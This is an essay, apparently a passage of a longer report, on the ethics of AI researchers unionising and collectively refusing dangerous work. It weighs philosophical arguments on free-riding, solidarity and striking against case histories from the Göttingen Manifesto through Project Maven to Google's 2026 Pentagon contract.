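The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many workers don't join unions. A worker gets the pay rise that a union negotiates whether or not she pays dues, and her dues alone hardly affect the result. According to Moorhouse, a critic of compulsory unionism, she does best by free-riding in a workplace with a union, next best by joining and paying, and worst where there is no union. But if everyone tries to free-ride, they may end up without a union. Olson overstated the role of compulsion when he said that large unions got most of their members that way, since unions in parts of Britain had many members but few compulsory-membership agreements. Still, the economist Jim Stanford (2021) reaches a worrying conclusion about systems, such as Australia's, that let each worker decide whether to pay.

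Free-riding may be unfair. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom for a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies when the enterprise is just and a person has accepted its benefits. The Prindle Institute's *Free Riders, Agency Fees, and the Fairness of Public Sector Unions* applies the idea to non-members who don't pay for collective bargaining but receive benefits that exist only because others are willing to pay.

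Robert Nozick objected that people can't create a debt just by giving someone a benefit. In his example from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to entertain one another. Nozick denies that you must give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening. The Washington Examiner's *Should you join your union?* makes the same point about someone who mows your lawn without asking, and treats joining a union as one charitable contribution among many. In Jason's *The Ethics of Closed Shops*, your neighbours lynch gang members. Jason argues that even if crime falls, you owe your neighbours nothing, because you find what they do appalling.

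These examples show that receiving a benefit isn't enough to create a duty, but many workers also accept the union's help, for example by asking it to defend them at a disciplinary hearing. The philosopher George Klosko argues that people can have a duty of fairness to contribute even to a benefit they never accepted, if everybody needs it and the burdens are fairly shared. Protection from arbitrary dismissal might qualify, but a slightly larger bonus would not. Jason adds that exceptionally talented workers might get better contracts on their own. This is plausible for a sought-after AI researcher, who may owe little to a union that bargains only over pay.

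Fair play is harder to apply when workers refuse for the sake of outsiders. The 1,000 people the project would injure benefit most from stopping it, and they don't work there. A colleague who likes the project gains nothing from its cancellation, so he isn't free-riding on those who stopped it. If a system endangered everyone, including the researchers, they would all gain from a refusal, but so would eight billion other people, and benefiting can't oblige all of them to pay union dues.

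Fairness still matters in two ways. If all the researchers have a duty to help prevent the injuries, those who leave it to their colleagues unfairly shift the burden, even if they gain nothing themselves. If a union wins a rule against firing anyone for refusing dangerous work, every employee gets protection she may one day need. A researcher who intends to rely on that rule has good reason to help pay for it.

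### Solidarity and whose judgement counts

In *A Moral Theory of Solidarity*, Kolers (2016) defines solidarity as political action on other people's terms, and holds that we can have a duty to show it even against our own conscience. Union members often use the word to mean standing by their colleagues, but according to Donahue's (2018) review, Kolers thinks we owe solidarity to whoever is treated most unfairly in a conflict, not to colleagues as such. On this view, supporters may privately try to argue those people out of a plan, but once it is set, supporters must follow it unless it would directly harm people who are even worse off.

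In the running example, the 1,000 people whom the project would injure are the ones it treats most unfairly. If the union votes to keep building in return for a bonus, Kolers's theory gives a researcher no reason to defer to the vote. It would give her more reason to follow a union that acted on the wishes of people in danger. Those people can sometimes make their wishes known, as when residents of a city that is about to install a surveillance system organise and make demands. But nobody can consult the victims of a future accident before knowing who they are.

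Donahue asks why someone couldn't defer to victims about the injustice but not about the remedy. That division would suit engineers, because people who live under surveillance know better than its designers what it does to them, but the designers know better which refusals would stop it. *The Normative Demand for Deference in Political Solidarity* finds a further value in deference, because bearing witness to people's experience of oppression may also show them respect. But a designer can listen to them and take their experience seriously without letting them choose her tactics.

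Kolers also discusses deference among people who work together over time. A member's doubts about a plan aren't automatically a reason to stay out of it. The member should raise them for critical discussion, partly to keep the relationship going. This is good advice for a researcher who wants to leave the union right after losing a vote. Kolers adds that relationships aren't enough on their own, since a group can choose unjust ends.

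Sally Scholz's account in *Political Solidarity* fits engineers more easily. On her view, a shared commitment to opposing an injustice unites people, whether or not they have suffered it themselves. Consumers who boycott grapes in support of farm workers can act in solidarity with them even if no farm worker joins the boycott. Once people make this commitment, they owe one another cooperation and respectful discussion, and they should criticise their own group's methods. But Donahue notes that Scholz seems to deny that anyone has a duty to make the commitment. Her theory therefore offers a lot of guidance on how a researcher should behave in a union but little on whether she must join one.

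### Freedom from a manager's whim

Reiff's case for unions starts from the fact that managers run companies by command. This saves everyone from negotiating over each task, but it also lets managers fire people or make their work miserable for arbitrary reasons. On the republican view of liberty, which Reiff traces to ancient Greece and Rome, nobody subject to another person's arbitrary will is free. He concludes that a just society that relies on companies also needs unions. Every firm except small family-run ones would have one, and employees would automatically become members when hired.

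Reiff's argument is about how to design a society, and most engineers don't live in the one he describes. It shows that they have a duty now only if we add a further premise, such as Rawls's "natural duty of justice", which requires people to help bring about just arrangements when doing so isn't too burdensome. Paying dues might fulfil that duty. The argument is harder to extend to striking, because Reiff doesn't count the right to strike among a union's core functions and would let a union trade it away for other benefits.

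In *The Right to Strike* (2018), Alex Gourevitch defends striking as a way to resist oppression and says that the right to strike takes priority over some economic liberties. Elsewhere he writes that this oppression includes unchecked managerial power and wage theft, which takes as much as $15 billion a year from low-wage workers. A highly paid engineer probably isn't a victim of wage theft, but her manager may have just as much unchecked power over what she builds.

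A right to strike doesn't oblige a worker to use it. Gourevitch, in a later paper quoted in Christensen's *Striking and the means principle* (2025), calls striking a good thing that is "even expected of workers". That is closer to a duty, but it rests on the value of workers freeing themselves. Engineers who gain control over their work could use it to demand more money for building the same harmful system. The people the system injures would then be subject to the union's power as well as the company's.

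Unions may help outsiders even when their members act in their own interest. O'Neill and White, in *Trade Unions and Political Equality*, note that the decline of unions is central to influential accounts of how the very rich gained disproportionate political power. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that the most effective way to ensure human survival in the face of AI may be through worker movements. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs might well slow it down and make other people safer. But staff at AI companies are paid to advance the technology, so they may have a financial interest in not slowing it down.

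None of these arguments gives every technology worker a duty to join whatever union exists. A researcher's best reason to join is what the union could prevent. If the union is the most promising way to stop the dangerous project and her membership would help, she can fulfil her duty to work with others by joining. If it will discuss only pay, she may do more good by organising a pledge, or by joining to change the union's priorities.

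### Reasons to stay out

Jason argues that compulsory membership violates freedom of association, because people should be free to join or not join any group. Reiff describes the same objection in his book on universal unionisation, that workers should not have to join a union or pay for it even if they benefit. He replies in his post that freedom of association includes no right not to associate. He argues that taking a job makes someone a union member, much as meeting the criteria for being a Texan makes someone a Texan. This argument is too broad, since it would also let a company enrol new employees in the owner's church.

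The Prindle Institute's *Freedom of Association and Right-to-Work Laws* (2016) defends the weaker claim that workers should be free not to join a union, but that this freedom doesn't require the law to ban jobs that make membership a condition. Jason worries that workers would have no real choice if every employer in their field imposed this condition. In a field with only a few employers, such as frontier AI, that could happen quickly.

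Whichever side is right about compulsion, a researcher could have a moral duty to join a union. Nobody should force people to help a friend in trouble, but they may do wrong by not helping. Jason similarly says that the value of unions could at most show that workers ought to join, not that anyone may compel them to.

Majority votes raise a more serious problem. Suppose most of the union's members vote to finish the dangerous system in exchange for better safety testing. If a researcher still thinks the system will injure people, the vote doesn't excuse her for working on it. Her promise to follow majority decisions gives her some reason to comply, but not enough to justify taking part in a serious wrong.

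A vote to refuse is usually easier on a dissenter's conscience. If she thinks the project is harmless, refusing may seem foolish to her, but it rarely requires her to wrong anybody. One exception is an engineer who believes that people will be hurt if she stops monitoring a system already in use. The union can often excuse such people and have enough refusals without them. If the 100 researchers vote 51 to 49 to refuse, it could exempt all 49 dissenters and still have far more than the 30 refusals it needs. It would have to distinguish real objectors from people who only wanted to keep their pay, perhaps by asking objectors to give part of their salary to the strike fund.

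Unions can also protect their members at the public's expense. Christensen quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who observed in 1995 that recent history was full of strikes to defend or increase the privileges of well-paid workers. An AI workers' union might oppose a safety rule because it would cut jobs, or defend a member who had hidden test results. A researcher has no duty to help with that. Whether she should leave the union depends on what it would do without her. If everyone who cares about the public resigns, the remaining members will find it easier to ignore outsiders.

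### Striking and strike-breaking

Strikes often harm people who have no part in the dispute. Christensen assumes that a strike is permissible only under conditions like those for a just war. It must have a just cause and a reasonable chance of success, it must be necessary, and it must not harm others excessively or target people who aren't liable to bear its burdens. He also notes the complaint that a strike can break professional obligations to clients. One reply, which he takes from James Muyskens, is that a strike to protect the quality of a service can be justified where a purely self-interested one would not be, and may even be required.

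Christensen focuses on strikes that use innocent people as a means. Andy, a baker's assistant, strikes for better pay, and Charlie, a customer, can't get his pumpernickel. If Andy only wants to reduce the bakery's profits, Charlie's loss is a side effect, and Andy's plan would still work if a friend baked Charlie a loaf. But if Andy strikes so that Charlie will write an angry review, the plan depends on Charlie being upset. *High Liberalism, Strikes, and Direct Action* replies to objections of this kind that strikers needn't intend harm and that their contract is with the employer, not the customers.

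A refusal to build a dangerous system does well on this test because it works by leaving the system unfinished. Customers who were looking forward to using the system would be disappointed, but the refusal would work just as well if they found something better. But if the researchers also shut down a tool that hospitals use, so that frightened patients would pressure the company, they would be using the patients much as Andy used Charlie.

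A strike also needs a way to end. *Stop pushing the bus*, a forum post, proposes that AI researchers refuse to work on capabilities while safety lags behind, and says that each researcher can make this decision alone. But researchers who judge alone when safety has caught up will go back to work on different days, and each return makes it easier for the company to carry on. A union could name the tests the system must pass and vote on whether it has passed them.

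Strike-breaking means working while others strike, or taking over their jobs. Lewis (1915), in *Solidarity and Scabbing*, describes working people who approve of punishing strike-breakers, sometimes even with violence, and middle classes who are shocked by this. Biondi, on the other hand, reports in *The ethics of using replacement workers* that critics of laws against replacement workers object that such laws stop employees from breaking ranks with their union.

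A refuser who goes back to work early may restart the project and may also break a promise. Both are strong reasons not to go back, but only if the strike is justified. Someone who works through a strike that opposes a necessary safety rule does nothing wrong. Breaking a justified strike wrongs the people the project endangers as well as the strikers. A worker who does so may still be excused if she needs the wages for her child's treatment, but less easily if she wants a promotion.

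Senior AI researchers who strike should persuade their colleagues without violence or threats. Levine, reporting on a talk by Gourevitch, observes that successful strikes often involve picket lines, sit-ins and strong moral pressure, and that many liberals who accept the right to strike are uneasy about this. Gourevitch defends some coercive tactics because the worst-off workers have little chance of winning without them. Senior AI researchers can't easily use that defence. Those with scarce skills can put pressure on the company just by staying away, and those who are easy to replace still have savings that a warehouse worker lacks.

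Labour law complicates the question. In the United States, it protects strikes over economic demands better than political strikes, according to *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike*. A union member has the clearest duty to strike when the cause is just, the plan could succeed, she has agreed to follow the vote and she can bear the loss. Some people on a project can bear that loss and others can't, so the duty is clearer for some than for others.

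### What to ask of whom

Suppose one person working on the dangerous system is a senior researcher with $4 million in savings. Another is an engineer whose employer sponsors her visa. A third labels data for a contractor and has enough money for two weeks' rent.

| Worker | What she might lose | What she probably owes | What would usually go beyond duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | Income and status | Speak openly, join, contribute money, and refuse if enough others will | Giving up her savings to fund the strike |
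| Engineer on a visa | Her right to live in the country | Tell colleagues she trusts what she thinks | Leading a public strike |
| Contract data worker | Her home | Avoid helping the company identify organisers | Organising other contractors |

The senior researcher is the natural person to ask first because of their savings and scarce skills. The data worker may still know something that nobody else does, such as which dangerous outputs keep appearing in the examples she labels. She could report this anonymously through the union. Abdalla similarly recommends discreet action for people on visas or with several dependents.

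Alan Chan's distinction between moral obligations and moral aspirations helps here, although the same act, such as calling a meeting, can be an obligation for one worker and an aspiration for another. The obligation not to build AI systems that enable genocide depends less on a worker's circumstances. An engineer may not build such a system just to keep her visa. The worse the wrong, and the more directly she would contribute to it, the more she must be prepared to give up to avoid taking part. Getting other people to refuse as well is a further demand, and a large personal risk can excuse her from it more easily.

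People who take smaller risks often owe support to those who take larger ones. Suppose 25 researchers can afford to refuse, and five others would join them if they could pay their rent. Unless those five join, the project will continue. If replacing their pay for a year takes $1 million, the 25 could cover it with $40,000 each. For people with large savings, that may be a reasonable price for preventing 1,000 injuries. If they could easily fund the other five, they can't excuse themselves by saying that the team is too small to succeed.

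Money can pay for an immigration lawyer, but it can't replace the right to live in a country. It would be better to find refusers who don't need visas and give the engineer safer work. Kolers's idea that supporters share the fate of those they support suggests a more demanding standard. If the company dismisses contractors for a campaign that the senior researcher backed, she shouldn't quietly return to work. Paying for the campaign also doesn't entitle her to decide how much the contractors will risk. Scholz asks advantaged members of a movement to renounce their privileges within it, which here would mean giving the contractors a real say before anyone stops work.

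### Taking up the slack

Suppose the researchers agree to choose the 30 refusers by lottery, and each refuser loses $200,000. If all 100 enter, each has a 30% chance of being chosen, so her expected loss is $60,000. If only 40 enter, the chance rises to 75% and the expected loss to $150,000. Must those 40 take on the larger risk because the other 60 stayed out?

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that our duty to help others shouldn't become more demanding because some people fail to do their part. In the lottery, this would limit each researcher's chance of having to refuse to 30%. With 40 people taking part, an average of 12 would refuse, and the project would go ahead. The limit would protect the willing researchers from an unfair burden, but their smaller sacrifice would help nobody.

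It seems more reasonable to let a person's burden grow until the loss is too much to ask of them. If two people see two children drowning in a shallow pond and one walks away, the other should save both. She can be angry with him afterwards, but the second child needs her help as much as the first. Likewise, a researcher with $4 million in savings should accept a 75% chance of losing $200,000 to prevent 1,000 injuries. But the data worker shouldn't have to lose her home because richer people kept out of the lottery.

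Those who didn't join the refusal and had no good excuse can still pay some of what they owe. If the 70 researchers who kept their jobs each gave $60,000, each of the 30 who refused would receive $140,000, and all 100 would end up $60,000 worse off. The visa holder could reasonably give less and the senior researcher more. A union could collect this money through dues before anyone refused, when nobody knew who would need it.

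## What have organised refusals by scientists and engineers achieved?

Asking thirty people to risk $200,000 each is reasonable only if refusals like theirs sometimes succeed. There are few well-documented cases, and most concern weapons. In several of them, the protesters never refused any work.

### Physicists against nuclear weapons and missile defence

In early 1957, the West German government wanted tactical nuclear weapons for its new army, the Bundeswehr. A group of nuclear physicists tried to talk the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, out of it. According to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, these talks seemed to have failed by 5 April, when Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly played down the danger of such weapons. A week later, eighteen nuclear scientists asked the government to give up nuclear arms and declared that none of them would help make, test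 or use any. Sachse (2016), in *Die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft und die Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs (1955–1984)*, counts four Nobel laureates among them. The eighteen also included the president of the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading research organisation, and seven directors or department heads at its institutes.

Adenauer's nuclear weapons plan didn't depend on the Göttingen scientists, though no government could have replaced them quickly. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, so the warheads would have to come from the United States, and nobody had asked the scientists to do the work they were refusing. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) treated their refusal as a hint accompanying a warning about the weapons.

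Adenauer received five of the eighteen on 17 April (Kraus 2007). Five months later his party won an absolute majority, and in March 1958 parliament voted to give the Bundeswehr the most modern weapons, including nuclear ones. Sachse attributes the eventual failure of the government's nuclear plans more to its Western allies' reservations than to the scientists' objection. The scientists had more influence on public debate. A national movement against nuclear arms followed in 1958, and the Association of German Scientists, founded in 1959, still traces its tradition to the declaration.

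American physicists tried a larger refusal in 1985. Campaigners at Cornell and the University of Illinois asked colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. By mid-1986 about 6,500 scientists had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's top twenty physics departments. But the SDI office still had more applications from universities than it could fund, and most of its budget went to companies and government laboratories anyway.

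Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, and the pledge may have helped by showing how many physicists opposed the programme. The pledge's effect is hard to separate from that of expert criticism. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) mentions that dozens of technical experts, including the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, argued in 1986 that nobody could reliably build and test such a complex system. The programme continued into the 1990s.

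### Project Maven

In 2018, Google was developing software for the Pentagon to analyse drone footage under a $9 million contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the company, signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Executives met some of the petitioners in April to discuss the project, but didn't reassure them.

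Nine engineers, the "Group of Nine", went further and refused to build an air gap, a physical separation between computers holding government data and other machines, according to Boag and colleagues. Google needed the air gap to compete for secret government work. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

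The protesters can take much of the credit for Google's decision not to renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company. How much the nine engineers added by refusing to build the air gap is less clear. Press reports suggested that it was not technically difficult and that Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. The nine mattered partly because colleagues respected them and managers didn't want to alienate them, even if Google could have replaced them.

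Google could also withdraw easily, because the contract was small and it could let it expire without breaking it. Later that year it dropped out of bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the necessary certifications, so the protest may not have been decisive.

Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after publishing it. But some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, according to a March 2026 New York Times report quoted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Turner, who worked as a research scientist at Google's main AI laboratory, spent much of that spring trying to stop a new military contract.

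### Two very different uses of pressure

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The protesters wanted Google to drop the contract because of Israel's war in Gaza. Google said that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work, and it kept the contract. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 within a week, according to the organisers.

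Google could dismiss the protesters without losing people it needed for Nimbus. By occupying offices, they also gave the company a reason to fire them other than their opinions about the contract. Some workers continued to object after the dismissals. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that 200 Google DeepMind workers, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May urging the company to drop its military contracts. That letter did not change Google's policy either.

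Staff at OpenAI had far more leverage in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had said it would hire them all. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

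A company with almost no staff would have been worth very little, so the threat probably mattered a great deal, although investors were pressing the board too. But the employees wanted to continue the same work under the same boss, not to refuse work they thought wrong. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put at risk. Microsoft's offer meant they could leave without sacrificing their careers. Researchers who refuse to build a dangerous system can't expect a rival to offer all of them jobs that don't involve building it.

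### The letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a Pentagon deal that would let the military use Google's AI for classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems can centralise power and make mistakes. They also argued that Google could not know how the military used its technology on classified networks.

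Google signed the contract that same day, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers cited by The Decoder think this wording isn't binding. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

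The letter kept gathering signatures and had about a thousand by early May, one DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Staff in Britain began a union campaign, which Nolan (2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*) links to the backlash. Benedict Collins (2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*) reported a director's resignation in June. The engineer Sofia Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Several other DeepMind workers had recently resigned or were leaving, according to a BBC report carried by Slashdot (2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*). A company can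 absorb departures spread over six months more easily than a joint walkout.

### Why Maven's opponents won and the later ones lost

The two Google campaigns had similar aims and the same employer, but much else had changed by 2026, and two cases aren't enough to show which change mattered most.

One explanation is that workers had lost bargaining power. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. She also said that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. This probably explains why fewer people signed, but it explains less well why Google could ignore the AI researchers its competitors most wanted to hire.

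Government pressure had also grown. When Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, so Google had reason to fear losing more than one contract. The contract was also probably worth more than Maven. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) cites a Reuters report that such deals were worth up to $200 million per laboratory, about 22 times Maven's $9 million. But Google had removed its ban on weapons work a year before Anthropic's dispute. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* argues that management had spent three years making sure it could accept such work. Pentagon pressure may have hastened a decision that Google's leaders already wanted to make.

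The share of staff who took part also differed, as the table shows. The percentages for Google are based on its parent company's total workforce, which was about 85,000 in early 2018 and more than 180,000 in 2024 and 2026.

| Case | Who took part | What they did or threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | Over half the faculty of the 20 leading physics departments | Promised not to seek or accept funds | Programme continued |
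| Maven, 2018 | About 5% of Google staff | Petitioned; a few resigned or refused work | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Over 90% of staff | Threatened to leave for Microsoft | Altman returned |
| Nimbus sit-ins, 2024 | Under 0.1% of Google staff | Occupied offices | Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | About 5% of DeepMind staff | Signed a letter | Google kept its military contracts |
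| Classified-work letter, 2026 | About 0.3% of Google staff, later 0.5% | Signed a letter | Google signed the deal |

A larger share of people refusing helps, but it doesn't decide the outcome. The SDI pledge had much more support among leading physicists than the Maven petition had at Google, yet it achieved less. The share of the total workforce can also be the wrong measure, because the outcome depends on how many of the people who can do the work refuse to do it. In the running example, 30 researchers could stop the project even if their company employed 180,000 people and they made up less than 0.02% of its staff.

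The 2026 signatories asked Google to reject the deal but did not jointly commit to any action if it went ahead. In 2018, managers had seen colleagues resign and nine engineers decline an assignment, so they had some reason to expect more resignations and refusals. OpenAI's board faced an explicit threat from nearly all of the company's staff. Boag and colleagues similarly conclude that letters and petitions have less power without a credible threat, stated or implied.

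Turner had reached a similar conclusion before the deal. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if a few people it could hardly replace were ready to leave. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act, and several senior employees indicated they would back him if he confronted Pichai.

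Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its lawsuit. According to the New York Times, this added to some officials' worries that Google might back out of a contract again. Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave over Google's own deal. Dean had left by August, but no public information connects his departure to the contract. Turner's theory that a few stars could have stopped the deal therefore remains untested. His plan also failed as soon as one man declined to lead it, a weakness that a broader pledge would not have.

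Timing may also have mattered. The Maven protesters had months to build pressure before the contract came up for renewal. In 2026, Google negotiated in private, and some employees still hadn't heard of the deal a week after it was signed. The letter went to Pichai on the day Google signed, too late for its organisers to turn 600 signatures into a commitment to refuse.

### What the larger record shows

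Boag and colleagues looked beyond the famous cases by using the Collective Action in Tech archive, whose creators search English-language news for protests, petitions, strikes and similar actions in the technology industry. From about 500 entries, they selected the 139 that were tagged "ethics" and dated from 2021 or earlier. These entries described 150 actions, since some covered more than one. At least one researcher classified each action using the political scientist Gene Sharp's list of nonviolent methods, and the team discussed uncertain cases.

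Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150 actions. There were also 13 assemblies of protest or support, 11 protest strikes and 9 attempts to build alternative institutions such as unions. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workers. It therefore provides a lot of evidence about how companies respond to letters and very little about what a large research strike could achieve.

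The researchers found that some early campaigns, especially in 2017 and 2018, won their demands through public pressure created by 1% to 3% of a company's workers. Companies then learned that they could often wait out a few weeks of bad press. In 2019, for example, hundreds of employees at GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, asked it to end a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but GitHub kept the contract.

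A larger action was more successful. In November 2018, more than 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and three months later Google stopped forcing employees to take disputes to private arbitration. The demand concerned working conditions, and Google could meet it without giving up a customer. Drawing on the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, Boag and colleagues argue that workers need more power to win demands that require their employer to give up more. They also discuss her example of a pork factory where workers in one department could stop the whole production line by not unloading the pigs. A small team that runs an AI company's training systems might have similar power.

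These findings are suggestive, but they don't establish a success rate. The archive often omits how many people took part. It also records single actions, so it doesn't show how much a particular letter contributed to a campaign or whether the employer later reversed its decision. The Maven protest, for example, still looked like a lasting victory in 2024 but no longer does.

### Missing failures and willing rivals

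Newspapers are more likely to cover a dispute that forces a famous company to change course than one that management ignores. Suppose workers organise 100 refusals and 10 succeed. If reporters cover nine of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures, a reader will find 27 cases and conclude that a third of refusals work, when only a tenth do.

In *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action*, a later study of the same archive, Anonymous and Chau matched actions from 2007 to 2022 with discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Ten actions, all in the United States, drew 47% of the comments, and nine of them involved mainly white-collar workers. Actions without blue-collar, contract or gig workers received 4.5 times as many comments as those with them. The study measured attention, not success, but it suggests that engineers may be generalising from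 a few disputes at rich American companies.

The record can also understate what refusals achieve, because some successes go unrecorded. A manager may drop a proposal because she expects her best engineers to object. Turner mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. Anticipated opposition could have influenced a decision like that without anyone signing a letter.

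Even a documented success may only move the work to another company. After Google left Maven, other contractors continued the project, and in 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir, a data-analysis company, a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google's staff had kept their company out of the project for a time, but the Pentagon still got its system. Delaying a system can still be valuable, though it is hard to tell how much delay Google's departure caused.

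In 2026 the Pentagon had even more alternatives to Google. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune's comparison of the two campaigns. If Google had refused, the letter's signatories could still have achieved one of their aims, which was to keep the company from becoming associated with harmful uses. Whether other suppliers step in matters much less to people who mainly want to avoid taking part in a wrong than to people who want to prevent it.

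Refusals that spread across an industry are harder to get around. The campaign against police use of facial recognition, like the Never Again pledge, put pressure on several companies at once. Boag and colleagues trace it from academic research in 2016 through a letter from 500 Amazon employees in 2018 to the mass protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. IBM then announced it would stop selling the technology, and Amazon suspended police use for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Employees deserve only part of the credit. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI went on selling to police, but the police lost some of their largest potential suppliers, which no campaign at a single company could have achieved.

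### When a refusal has a reasonable chance

Collins's argument for a duty to organise applies only where the group could produce the outcome. The cases help a researcher judge that ability, though they can't put a number on it. She should first ask whether the employer needs the work her colleagues would withhold. The Göttingen physicists were eminent and united, but Adenauer could buy what he wanted from abroad. The 100 researchers in the running example are better placed because the company can replace only 29 of them.

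She should also ask what managers would lose by agreeing. Thirty refusals might easily persuade a company to let a $9 million contract lapse, but not to defy a government that could shut it out of a whole market. For that, she would need many more people, or support from customers, regulators and staff at rival companies. If a rival would finish the same system within weeks, a refusal at one company is unlikely to prevent the 1,000 injuries, so her duty may be to contact people elsewhere before asking anyone to risk their job.

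Finally, managers need to believe that the refusal will happen. A letter can help her find 30 willing colleagues, but after 2018 she shouldn't expect it to change a company's decision without a commitment behind it. Building that commitment takes time, so she should start as soon as she hears of a project. In February 2026 Turner was warning colleagues about reports that Google was close to a Pentagon deal, and the company signed one two months later.

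## Are workers at AI laboratories able to act together?

On Collins's account, a researcher has a duty to help organise only if the group could succeed and she could help without unreasonable sacrifice. Whether these conditions hold at a frontier AI laboratory depends on how badly the company needs its researchers, whether enough of them want the same thing, and what the company may lawfully do to those who act.

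### Scarce researchers and unvested shares

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that AI researchers can avoid most of the struggle that unions face at companies like Starbucks. An employer that can easily replace its workers can fire everyone who organises, even where that is illegal. But Alexander puts the value of a good AI researcher at tens of millions of dollars. He thinks that if a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it.

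Pay on that scale is evidence of scarcity, because a company would be unlikely to offer it if someone cheaper could do the work. But it is evidence about very few people, like the handful of stars at Google in whom Turner placed his hopes. Suppose the company in the running example could replace any of its 100 researchers except three. Those three could stop the project on their own, but the other 97 couldn't, even if they all refused.

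According to Ariella Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Google DeepMind is so worried about people leaving its London office that it hasn't laid anyone off in years. Her interviewees also thought that models might change faster than the company could train new staff to work on them. The interviewees support the union campaign there, so they have an interest in believing this.

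Researchers also have a lot to lose. Much of their pay comes as shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and someone who leaves usually forfeits the rest. If our researcher has $3 million in unvested shares, her personal cost of refusing rises from $200,000 to $3.2 million. If a conditional pledge has a 10% chance of taking effect, her expected cost of signing rises from $20,000 to $320,000. Employers know that unvested shares and higher pay keep people from leaving. Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (2026), recounts that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google raised salaries and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

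OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to list on the stock market within about a year, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Before a listing, staff have a strong reason to keep quiet and wait. Afterwards, those who have sold shares could live for years without a salary, so more of them might be willing to refuse, though the company may need them less by then.

### If AI does the research

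Lovely points out that AI researchers are trying to make themselves obsolete. He argues that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else loses theirs. Alexander thinks this could begin in 2027. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before companies can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable.

The laboratories' own figures suggest the worry is reasonable. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In September it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still had to step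 in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

These companies benefit from seeming close to automation, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led the work. Even if the figures are accurate, a model that leads a quarter of the work doesn't replace a quarter of the researchers, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and check the results.

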